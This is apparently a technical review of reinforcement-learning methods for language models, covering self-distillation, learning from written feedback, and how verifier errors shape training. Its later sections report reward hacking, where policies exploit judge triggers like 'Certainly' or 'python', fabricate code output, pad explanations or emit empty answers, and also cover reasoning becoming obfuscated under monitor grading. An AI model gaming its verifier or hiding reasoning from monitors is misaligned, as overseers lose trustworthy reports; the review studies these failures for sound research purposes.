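SDPO can also run without written feedback, using only passing rollouts. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on four science subjects and a tool-use task, with two starting models, and report a final accuracy of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. (The individual scores average 70.0% and 66.8%.) Most of that gap comes from chemistry, where the Olmo model reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. Without chemistry, the averages are 67.4% and 67.1%.

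In biology, GRPO overtook SDPO during training. After one hour, Qwen3-8B had reached 50.6% with SDPO and 35.1% with GRPO, but after five hours it had reached 56.8% with SDPO and 59.9% with GRPO. The Olmo model showed the same reversal.

### Stabilising the teacher

Because the teacher shares the policy's weights, a bad update can damage both. Hübotter and colleagues therefore let the teacher change slowly. In the programming runs, each update set the teacher's weights to 99% of their old values plus 1% of the policy's, so the starting weights still made up 37% after 100 updates. Another version kept the teacher close to the starting model by blending the two models' token probabilities. In the science and tool-use runs, they also replaced the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that had been more stable in earlier work on distillation.

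A teacher that copied the current policy reached 36.1% on LiveCodeBench before training diverged. A teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%, the slowly updated one 49.3% and the blended one 50.6%. Slowing the teacher's updates clearly helps, but the evidence for updating it at all is weaker because the last three scores are close together.

The policy must also be good enough at using feedback. SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO with the smallest Qwen3 models and was worse with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Mixing in GRPO's advantages, at nine parts to one, helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones.

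### Later tests and criticism

In *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the five tasks without written feedback, using the original settings and longer training. The table gives the best average accuracy for Qwen3-8B within each time limit.

| Method | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
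| SDPO | 64.8% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Sample routing | 66.9% | 75.5% | 77.4% |

The replication reproduced SDPO's early lead over GRPO but not its final one. At five hours GRPO was ahead on average because of biology, where it reached 68.1%, well above the 59.9% in the original paper. Averaged over the other four tasks, SDPO was still slightly ahead, at 74.2% against 73.6%, although it led only in chemistry and physics. Between five and ten hours SDPO never improved on its best score for any task, and its training runs often collapsed.

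Li and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse. First, training a passing rollout to resemble another passing rollout arbitrarily favours one correct solution over another. (The original paper instead describes showing the teacher the passing rollout itself.) Second, the teacher becomes less certain as training continues, so its corrections become noisier. Their own method, sample routing, uses GRPO for passing rollouts and SDPO for failed ones, and gives less weight to positions where the teacher is unsure. Although they were promoting a rival method, their chemistry test supports the first explanation, because restricting SDPO to failed rollouts kept most of its benefit. *I-SDPO* (2026) restricts distillation further, to groups where every rollout fails.

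Kim and colleagues found a more serious problem in mathematics. They trained on 14,000 competition problems, with a teacher that could see a full correct solution. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO lowered it by about 40%.

The cause appears to be that a model stops expressing doubt when it can see the answer. On 100 problems, the DeepSeek model's responses averaged 13,054 tokens without help and 182.5 uses of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With a full solution in the prompt, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 uses. A policy trained to match this teacher learns to write confidently without the solution that justified the teacher's confidence, and it loses habits that help it notice its own mistakes.

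Two experiments support this explanation. Fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written with a solution in view cut AIME accuracy from 54.8% to 20.2%, while fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without one lowered it only to 51.0%. Kim and colleagues also penalised ten words that express doubt during ordinary GRPO training. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO.

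They argue that the loss of doubt does less harm when the training and test questions are similar. The chemistry set has only six main types of problem, and the LiveCodeBench run tested the model on its training questions. When they varied the number of maths training problems, SDPO learned quickly with up to 128 problems, and its responses were up to eight times shorter than GRPO's. With 512 problems it fell behind GRPO, and even with the full training set it still scored below the untrained model on unseen benchmarks.

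However, their teacher read solutions, and a verifier's message usually reveals much less. Keeping only the solution's final write-up, without the reasoning, reduced the damage. This suggests that a short error message might be safer still, but they didn't test one.

Other groups also report failures in mathematics, with different symptoms. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO's score on Qwen3-8B-Base fell to zero within 20 steps while its responses grew much longer. In *STEPS* (2026), which used a reasoning version of the model, responses shrank and the policy became less certain within 150 to 200 steps, across a range of settings. The different starting models may explain the different symptoms. In *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026), combining self-distillation with reward-based training outperformed GRPO on every benchmark, so the failures are stronger evidence against relying on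 the teacher alone than against self-distillation in general.

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with several baselines, including SDPO with written feedback. GPT-4o wrote the messages for maths problems. Averaged over eight benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.8% with SDPO and 39.6% with GRPO, while Qwen3-4B scored 61.5% with SDPO and 61.2% with GRPO. These near ties provide no evidence that written feedback makes SDPO better than GRPO on unseen maths problems. They don't contradict the LiveCodeBench result, because the subject, the source of the messages and the test questions all differ.

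### Learning from revised answers

A policy can read written feedback, use it to write a better answer, and learn to write that answer without the feedback. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this with RLTF-SD in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The policy answers a prompt, a larger model criticises the answer, and the policy revises it. The update then changes the probability of the revised answer given only the original prompt.

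Each revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts at the jacket problem pass, a passing revision gets +0.75 and a failing one gets −0.25. If the program subtracted the revisions' own average instead, every advantage would be zero when all the revisions passed, even if the policy still usually failed without feedback. Subtracting the first attempts' average gives passing revisions a positive advantage until the first attempts all pass too.

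The policy wrote the revision with the criticism in its prompt and might have been unlikely to write it otherwise, which can bias the update. The standard correction multiplies the update by the ratio of the revision's probability without the criticism to its probability with it. For a long answer, this ratio is a product of many factors and becomes extremely variable. If each of 100 tokens is 5% less probable without the criticism, the ratio falls to 0.006. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving out the correction and accepting some bias.

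Their second method, RLTF-FM, trains the policy to predict the criticism of its own answers alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. For the failed jacket rollout, the extra target would be "Step 3: 10% of 60 is 6, not 0.6." This doesn't directly teach the policy to write 6, but the researchers argue that it improves the internal representations the policy also uses to answer, even when passes are too rare for rewards to teach much. Their theory covers only an early stage of training, with fixed rollouts and a simplified policy.

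The table shows first-attempt accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters wrote the criticism. In the two-attempt version of GRPO, the policy also read the criticism, but nothing trained it to answer without the criticism.

| Task | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
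| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

On two of the three puzzles, reading criticism between attempts did not improve first attempts until the training objective targeted those attempts. Binary Matrix was a large exception, and Wu and Raghunathan's generator also improved its first attempts in a loop that rewarded only the last revision. The gains in mathematics were much smaller than on the puzzles, where the test problems resembled the training ones. RLTF-SD did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each criticism with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, so the content of the messages contributed to the gain. Some of that content was knowledge from a much larger model, and a compiler or test suite couldn't have supplied it.

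Fine-tuning on answers written with access to a solution damaged the DeepSeek model in Kim and colleagues' experiment. RLTF-SD could have the same problem if a criticism reveals most of the solution, although its reward at least penalises revisions that fail.

### Using messages only after total failure

A group with both passes and failures already gives GRPO a signal. MulFeRL therefore asks for a message only when all eight rollouts fail. The message describes the group's main mistake and how to fix it. The program inserts it into a fixed slot at the start of the policy's reasoning and samples eight new rollouts, with at most two such rounds. What happens next depends on the verifier:

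- If some of the new rollouts pass, the program applies GRPO to that group.
- If they all pass, it pairs them with failures from the previous round and trains the policy to prefer the passes.
- If every round fails, it makes no update.

The message remains in the prompt during these updates, so the policy directly learns to answer well after reading it. First attempts improve only if that ability carries over, and it did in the researchers' tests. MulFeRL averaged 46.3% over the eight benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B and 68.4% with Qwen3-4B, well above GRPO and SDPO. Removing the extra rounds lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 78.7% to 70.8%, the same as GRPO.

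MulFeRL uses up to 24 rollouts per prompt, compared with eight for GRPO, and it took more computing time. The main ablations don't include a run with the same extra rollouts but without the feedback message, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from more sampling on hard problems.

### Feedback as an input

A feedback-conditional policy takes feedback as a description of the answer it should write. Hübotter and colleagues describe these methods as learning which answers lead to which feedback, usually by supervised training. The program puts the feedback before the answer that the policy originally wrote, then trains the policy to reproduce that answer. At deployment, the developer supplies favourable feedback, such as "Every step is correct", and the policy writes an answer to match.

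If training fits the policy's own rollouts perfectly, the result follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y \mid x, f) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,p(f \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,p(f \mid x, y')}$$

where p(f | x, y) is the probability that output y receives feedback f. If the only feedback is an accurate pass or fail, asking for a pass leaves the policy's passing rollouts and removes the rest. With a pass rate of a quarter, each passing rollout becomes four times as probable.

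Given the message "Step 3: 10% of 60 is 6, not 0.6", a feedback-conditional policy learns to write 0.6, because the answers that receive this message contain 0.6, whereas SDPO makes 0.6 less probable. The conditional policy can learn from every rollout, including failures, but Hübotter and colleagues point out that it doesn't use the feedback to identify which part of a failed rollout caused the failure. It also has to generalise when the training data contain no favourable feedback for a prompt, because it has never seen a good answer to that prompt.

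### When the model misreads the message

Suppose the message is only "expected 198, got 181.8", and the teacher misreads it as meaning that the discount was too large. The probability of the correct "20" in step 1 might fall from 0.95 to 0.38, an advantage of −0.92, while that of the mistaken "0.6" falls only from 0.60 to 0.57, an advantage of −0.05. SDPO would then discourage the correct step and barely discourage the mistake. Its loss doesn't include the reward, so it can't detect this. Later rollouts would still fail and produce new messages, but a teacher with nearly the same weights may misread those too. If the message barely changes the teacher's predictions, every advantage is close to zero and the policy learns almost nothing from it.

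A model that consistently misunderstands something can therefore reinforce its own misunderstanding. *GATES* (2026) also raises this risk, and its method distils only when several of the teacher's attempts agree on an answer. This filters out random misreadings, but a systematic one could pass because the attempts would agree on the wrong answer.

The weak results with small models fit this account, since those models are worse at using feedback. The quality of the messages also matters. In the MulFeRL experiments with Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's messages with those of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. SDPO's average fell from 61.5% to 57.9%, below the 61.2% that GRPO reached without messages. MulFeRL's fell from 68.4% to 61.3%, so the poor messages removed nearly all of its advantage over GRPO.

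Even clear feedback may have little effect. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes an SDPO run that was still failing one prompt at step 80 because its code wasn't in the required block, although the feedback described exactly this error. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the strengths of a competing method.

The methods differ in whether anything checks how the policy understood the message:

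| Method | Effect of misreading an accurate message | Effect of an inaccurate message |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Can penalise sound tokens and spare the error | The same, even if the policy reads it correctly |
| RLTF-SD | A revision that fails gets no positive credit | The same |
| RLTF-FM | The real message corrects the policy's prediction | The policy learns to predict false criticism |
| MulFeRL | No update unless a new rollout passes | The same |
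| Feedback-conditional policy | Links the message to the wrong feature of the answer | Learns a false link between answer and message |

RLTF-SD and MulFeRL are safer because the verifier tests the policy's response to the message before rewarding it. This protection requires extra rollouts and a correct verdict from the verifier. The two methods also can't learn from a message before any attempt has passed, as SDPO can.

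## How verifier errors change what is learned

RLTF-SD and MulFeRL test a revision before rewarding it, which helps only if the verdict is right. In tests on competition maths that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based answer checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model verifier produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. What a policy learns depends on these error rates, but even more on whether it can learn to cause the errors.

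### Errors that strike at random

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong rollout with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻, regardless of what the rollout contains. A correct rollout then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

If a fraction p of rollouts are truly correct, the mean reward is ρ⁺ + Jp. Subtracting this mean gives correct rollouts an average advantage of J(1 − p) and wrong ones −Jp. With a perfect verifier, these advantages would be 1 − p and −p, so random errors multiply the average advantage by J.

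GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. In the jacket problem, p is 0.25. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, J is 0.7, the mean reward is 0.275 and the standard deviation is 0.447. Correct rollouts get an average advantage of +1.18 and wrong ones −0.39, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under a perfect verifier. The gap between them shrinks from 2.31 to 1.57.

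Swapping the two error rates leaves J at 0.7 but reduces the gap further, to 1.45. On a problem that the policy usually fails, false positives add more variance than false negatives, and the division turns that variance into a weaker signal. This may help explain a coding result in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026). With J at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

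Rad and colleagues model how the share of wrong rollouts changes under GRPO. The share falls towards zero if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero and rises towards one if J is negative. They conclude that random errors affect the rate of learning and not its final result, but the delay can be long. In their model, the remaining error eventually falls as 1/t² over t steps with a perfect verifier, but only as 1/t if there are any false negatives. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps, instead of about three times as many.

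The conclusion also depends on the training rule. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) that when the objective penalises drift from a reference model, random errors lower the pass rate at which training settles, because they weaken the reward signal but not the penalty. By their formula, a policy that starts at a 25% pass rate, with the error rates above and a strong penalty (a weight of 1), settles at about 57% instead of 81%, and more training would not close the gap.

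Experiments show that training can tolerate many wrong rewards, but not always. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. J, the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, was only 0.2 in that run. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. In another study, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

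### Errors that the policy can trigger

The derivation assumes that the error rates don't depend on what the policy writes. Cai and colleagues state the same assumption for their model and acknowledge that real verifiers can break it, for example when a stock phrase makes a judge more lenient.

Suppose a judge accepts any solution that opens with "Certainly", and the policy begins 4% of its jacket rollouts this way, whether or not they are correct. The false positive rate is only 4% and J is high, at 0.96. However, every rollout with that opener passes and gets an advantage of +1.60, while the rest average −0.07. Training therefore makes the opener more common, which raises the false positive rate. Once every rollout starts with "Certainly", the false positive rate is 100%, J is 0, and all eight rollouts in every group pass, so the policy learns nothing from them.

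The policy can exploit a systematic false positive by learning to produce whatever triggers it. Random false positives reward a different mistake each time, so they don't reinforce any particular one. False negatives are usually less harmful, even when they are systematic, because the policy earns more reward by avoiding whatever triggers them.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested these differences by adding errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with each faulty verifier, and then measured how often a single attempt was truly correct:

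| Verifier during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects a common way of formatting formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
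| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers say that the random errors and the systematic false negatives delay learning. That description fits Qwen well, but OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. An extreme false negative, rejecting every correct answer written in English, had a surprisingly mild effect. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

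The two trigger words led to very different results because the policy learned a whole style of writing along with each word. With "Certainly", it added the word to mostly sound working. With "python", it wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output, giving −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a trigger's conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it:

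$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here S_t is the set of outputs with trigger t, and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. A phrase would have a conditional advantage of +0.58 if half of the jacket rollouts containing it were correct, and −0.58 if none were.

About 60 further OLMo runs each used a three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the original outputs, and the policy trained with that trigger repeated the prompt over and over and was correct 2% of the time. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of the original outputs. It disappeared during training, and the policy reached 89% accuracy. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage mostly became more common along with correct work, and accuracy then stalled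 below the level that a perfect verifier allows.

The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how training will turn out. Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the results worse, probably because the policy learned to shift its answers in one direction. The same error can also affect two models differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier error triggered by that word did it no harm.

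A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When the verifier accepted "python" 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the trigger, probably because honest attempts eventually passed more often.

Egashira and colleagues then replaced the faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this on one step in ten, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. The "python" collapse still happened, but more slowly, and preventing it required the perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so nearly all the training signal came from the steps that used the perfect one.

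These patterns held across three seeds, three training rules and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the researchers chose the errors themselves and used only arithmetic. Naturally occurring errors vary more. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) looks at wrong programs that pass the original tests of MBPP, a set of simple Python problems. Gupta and Joshi report that these leaks inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems, and that the policy didn't exploit them more over 800 steps. Each leak is specific to one problem, so there may have been no general trick to learn. Language-model judges have weaknesses that apply across problems. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a policy's outputs were eventually just the words "Thought Process:", and in another, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

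### A task with an exact score for reasons

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate how good the reasoning in a rollout really was, which is not possible in most of these studies. The task concerns gates, which are sets of access rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email. A gate decides each case from ten features, including the user's role, the destination and any earlier violations. There are 124,416 possible cases, few enough for a program to check them all.

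The policy receives a case, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A program extracts the features the explanation cites and compares them with the minimal sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. The true score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason) and recall (the share of features in the best-matching reason that the explanation cites), minus penalties for excess length or a wrong decision. This score is a process reward because it depends on the reasons given, but it evaluates them as a set rather than as a sequence of steps.

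The researchers built seven kinds of degraded verifier:

- Outcome-only checks that the explanation states the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- Sufficiency checks how far the cited features guarantee the decision, but doesn't penalise irrelevant ones.
- Recall-only likewise has no penalty for irrelevant features.
- Extraction noise flips whether each feature counts as cited, with a fixed probability.
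- Coarse categories treat related features as the same.
- Outdated rules leave out one of the gate's rules.
- A language-model judge replaces the program that extracts the cited features.

Before any training, the verifiers were audited on prepared explanations, some accurate, some incomplete, and some padded with every available feature. The main measure was selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. This is the reverse of accuracy as Razin and colleagues define it. The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. The sufficiency verifier had a selection error of 0.208, because it does not penalise padding. The audit also recorded whether a verifier's scores were too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic).

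They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps with each verifier, while the exact verifier scored every rollout without affecting the weights. Before training, the model had a true score of 0.731 on 96 cases from gates left out of training. The table uses a second audit, on the training gates, which also covered the judge and the outdated rules. Paired numbers come from two seeds.

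| Training verifier | Selection error | Bias | Final true score | Steps with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | Optimistic | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | Optimistic | 0.714 | 137 |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | Pessimistic | 0.821 | 0 |
| 15% noise | 0.192 | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
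| 30% noise | 0.351 | Pessimistic | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | Optimistic | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | Pessimistic | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 | 26 |

The policy trained with the sufficiency verifier learned to pad its explanations with features that didn't matter. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on the held-out cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, for a true score of 0.55, but the verifier gave it 1.00. The explanations did not get longer overall, so a check on length would have missed the padding.

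With the outcome-only verifier, the policy almost stopped learning. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so the scores within a group were identical in 137 of 150 steps. The final true score, 0.714, was within the margin of error of the starting score.

Noise weakened the training signal without giving the policy anything to exploit. It did more damage than one might expect from the error rates, because a 15% chance of an error on each of ten features puts at least one error in 80% of explanations. The last three verifiers did little or no harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly, even though their scores were often wrong.

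### How far the audit predicts the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise these results in a formula. Damage, the true score lost compared with exact training, is roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of steps that carried a signal. The constant of proportionality is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so an optimistic verifier did 2.3 times as much damage as a pessimistic one for the same amount of misleading signal.

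That ratio needs careful reading. Sufficiency and 15% noise had similar selection errors and ended with similar true scores, so sufficiency comes out as more harmful only because its damage occurred in about 60% of the steps. The researchers also fitted the formula after these runs had finished.

They then repeated the experiment with different software and two models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. The same four patterns appeared, and sufficiency did some damage in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trained weights, numerical precision and the length of training, but none accounted for the difference. The constants fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Their ratio was 3.2, but its interval, from 1.0 to 10.5, is too wide to show much about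 the size of the asymmetry. The damage from 15% noise in these runs was less than 0.02 at both seeds, while the damage from sufficiency with the same setup was 0.083 and 0.093, which is more direct evidence that optimistic errors are worse.

The researchers also adapted 14 real sets of public access rules, training on nine and testing on the other five. This experiment was inconclusive because the model already did well on such rules. Even the exact verifier gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps, and none of the damage was distinguishable from zero. When the researchers tested the first experiment's padding model on real rules, it cited nearly every feature and still got the highest combined score of any version, 0.779. An average of precision and recall can hide padding even when the verifier measures both exactly.

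The audit seems to succeed where Egashira and colleagues found that initial error rates fail, but the two measure different things. An initial error rate covers only what the policy writes at the start of training. The audit's prepared explanations included padding, which the policy took up only during training. An audit can therefore warn of an exploit that its designers thought to include, but it would probably have missed the invented Python output unless the examples had included a similar answer.

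### Whether finer feedback offers more to exploit

A verifier that scores every step has more chances to be wrong than one that checks only the final answer. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the hardest to exploit because they are based on known answers. It also warns that step scores can encourage wordy steps with little content.

Training runs support the concern when the step scores come from a learned process reward model (PRM). *Reward Under Attack* (2026) proposes that a sound PRM should give the same score when only the wording of a solution changes. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that a policy trained against a PRM lost 43% of its reward gain when its solutions were rephrased, so much of the gain came from style. In another study they cover, using a PRM's score as the reward for whole solutions cut a small model's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.1%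 to 31.2%.

A policy can exploit the way its solution is divided into steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on the scores of a process reward model (PRM) built from labelled steps. After about 30 iterations, it began producing empty or nearly empty answers, which the PRM scored highly. When the policy was trained with another PRM, built from the same solutions but with labels from the paper's unsupervised method, it put its whole solution into one long step. If a rule multiplies step scores, five steps that each score 0.95 give 0.77, while a single step with that score gives 0.95. The policy in VPPO instead split its work into many small steps.

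However, the access-rule experiment separates the effects of detailed feedback from those of inaccurate feedback. The exact verifier gave far more detailed feedback than the outcome-only one, and the policy improved without finding anything to exploit. The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers also gave more detailed feedback, but they did not penalise irrelevant features, and the policy did no better with them than with the check that ignored reasons. Detail makes an approximate verifier riskier because the verifier then rewards more kinds of behaviour that no one has checked.

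Structural checks can limit what the policy gains from these errors. Gupta and Joshi report that consulting a PRM only when every rollout in a group fails avoided the exploitation seen when the PRM supplied the whole reward. VPPO gives a failed rollout at most half the credit of a passing one, so exploiting the PRM can never earn more credit than a correct answer. Other checks prevent one specific exploit. Some policies trained on logic puzzles listed the answer for each example instead of finding the general rule, and a stricter verifier kept the gap between measured and true reward near zero. Such checks usually suit only one task. They also do not correct the outcome verifier's errors, so a wrong solution that passes still earns full credit.

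### What grading does to the reasoning text

People and monitoring programs read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted as it did. One objection to grading reasoning steps is that it trains the model to write reasoning that the grader scores highly. The model can raise its grade by reasoning better, but also by leaving out a step that would have lowered it. Anyone who reads the reasoning later may then find fewer signs of a problem that is still there.

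Arunkumar and colleagues note that Baker and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of obfuscation when they optimised a policy strongly against a model that reads its explanations. They also cite Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), who found that training on preferences makes a model's explanations less faithful to its behaviour. Kim and colleagues found a somewhat similar effect in self-distillation, where the policy stopped expressing doubt without becoming more accurate.

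Arunkumar and colleagues' own run with a language-model judge did no measurable harm, but it lasted only 150 steps. They also compared the explanations with the gate's reasons, not the model's, so the run can't show whether the policy learned to conceal anything. The padding result is still a warning for anyone who relies on such text, because the explanations named the right reasons among so many irrelevant ones that a reader couldn't tell which had decided the case.

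Grading can also target faithfulness directly. Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that lets another model predict what the policy would do if the question changed, although a policy might still learn to exploit weaknesses in the predicting model.

Among the methods that use fault locations, the objection applies more strongly to VPPO and FAULT than to SRPO. VPPO and FAULT change the reward of particular steps, so a policy can earn more reward by leaving an error out of its written reasoning. SRPO uses the location only to choose where to restart, which creates much less incentive to disguise a mistake, although training on final results still changes the reasoning text indirectly.

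## Why earlier verifier results change meaning as the model learns

The false positive rate of the judge that accepts anything opening with "Certainly" rises from 4% to 100% as the policy learns to exploit it, even though the judge itself does not change. A verifier's results can also change meaning when the policy improves without exploiting the verifier. More of the policy's outputs are then correct, so a larger share of rejections are mistakes. The remaining wrong outputs can be harder to recognise, which raises the verifier's error rates. The policy may also learn to recover from steps that used to ruin its answers, so old step values no longer apply. Records of which prompts are hard and which criticism helps also go out of date.

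These changes are easy to confuse. Strictly, verifier staleness is a fixed verifier's loss of accuracy as the policy's outputs move away from those the verifier was built or tested on. The term covers the rise in error rates but not the other three changes.

### The same rejection at different accuracies

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, and that these rates never change. If the policy is right half the time, 1,000 rollouts include 500 correct ones, of which the verifier rejects 25, and 500 wrong ones, of which it rejects 450. About 5% of its rejections are therefore mistakes. Once the policy is right 90% of the time, the verifier rejects 45 of 900 correct rollouts and 90 of 100 wrong ones, so a third of its rejections are mistakes. In general, with accuracy p, false positive rate ρ⁺ and false negative rate ρ⁻,

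$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{\rho^- p}{\rho^- p + (1-\rho^+)(1-p)}$$

| Policy's accuracy | Rejected outputs that are correct | Accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.8% | 24% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 99% | 85% | 0.1% |

Once the model's accuracy exceeds about 95%, most of the verifier's rejections are mistakes, so an individual rejection is less trustworthy than it was earlier in training. GRPO also penalises each rejected answer more heavily as rejections become rarer. The average update still points in the right direction, as it does with other random errors.

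This matters most for methods that start from a failed rollout and look for the error in it, such as SRPO. In the example, a third of the failures at 90% accuracy contain no error. Step labels have the same problem. If 27% of steps were wrong, as in PRM800K, the PRM that recognised 95% of correct steps and 31% of wrong ones would be right about 70% of the time when it flagged a step as wrong. If the policy improved until only 5% of its steps were wrong, the PRM would be right about 25% of the time.

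Interpreting an audit also requires the base rate. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. A checker that accepted no wrong answers would produce that figure if it accepted 90% of correct answers from a policy with 86% accuracy, or only half of correct answers from a policy with 56% accuracy.

### Mistakes that are harder to recognise

The 95% and 10% above were fixed by assumption. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such rates depend on which model wrote the outputs. They had each of 15 language models generate solutions and verify every model's solutions. The verifiers read a problem and a solution, without a reference answer, then wrote out some reasoning and gave a verdict.

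The maths part covered 2,347 problems from eight benchmarks. Each generator wrote 64 solutions per problem, and the verifiers judged eight of them, half correct and half wrong where possible. The true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions that a verifier rejects. To compare generators fairly, the researchers measured this rate only on problems where every generator produced at least one wrong solution.

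As a verifier, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B (true negative rates of 0.68 and 0.17). How often it recognised correct solutions depended much less on which model wrote them. The pattern held for nearly all the verifiers, and also for knowledge questions and reasoning in ordinary language.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak generators often contradict themselves, which a verifier can notice without solving the problem. Strong generators may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the incomplete list, so the solution looks sound. In a larger check, in which a language model classified the errors, surface-level mistakes like self-contradiction became less common as generators got stronger. A better verifier didn't necessarily help. On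 strong generators' solutions, filtering with GPT-4o improved results only slightly more than filtering with Qwen2.5-7B.

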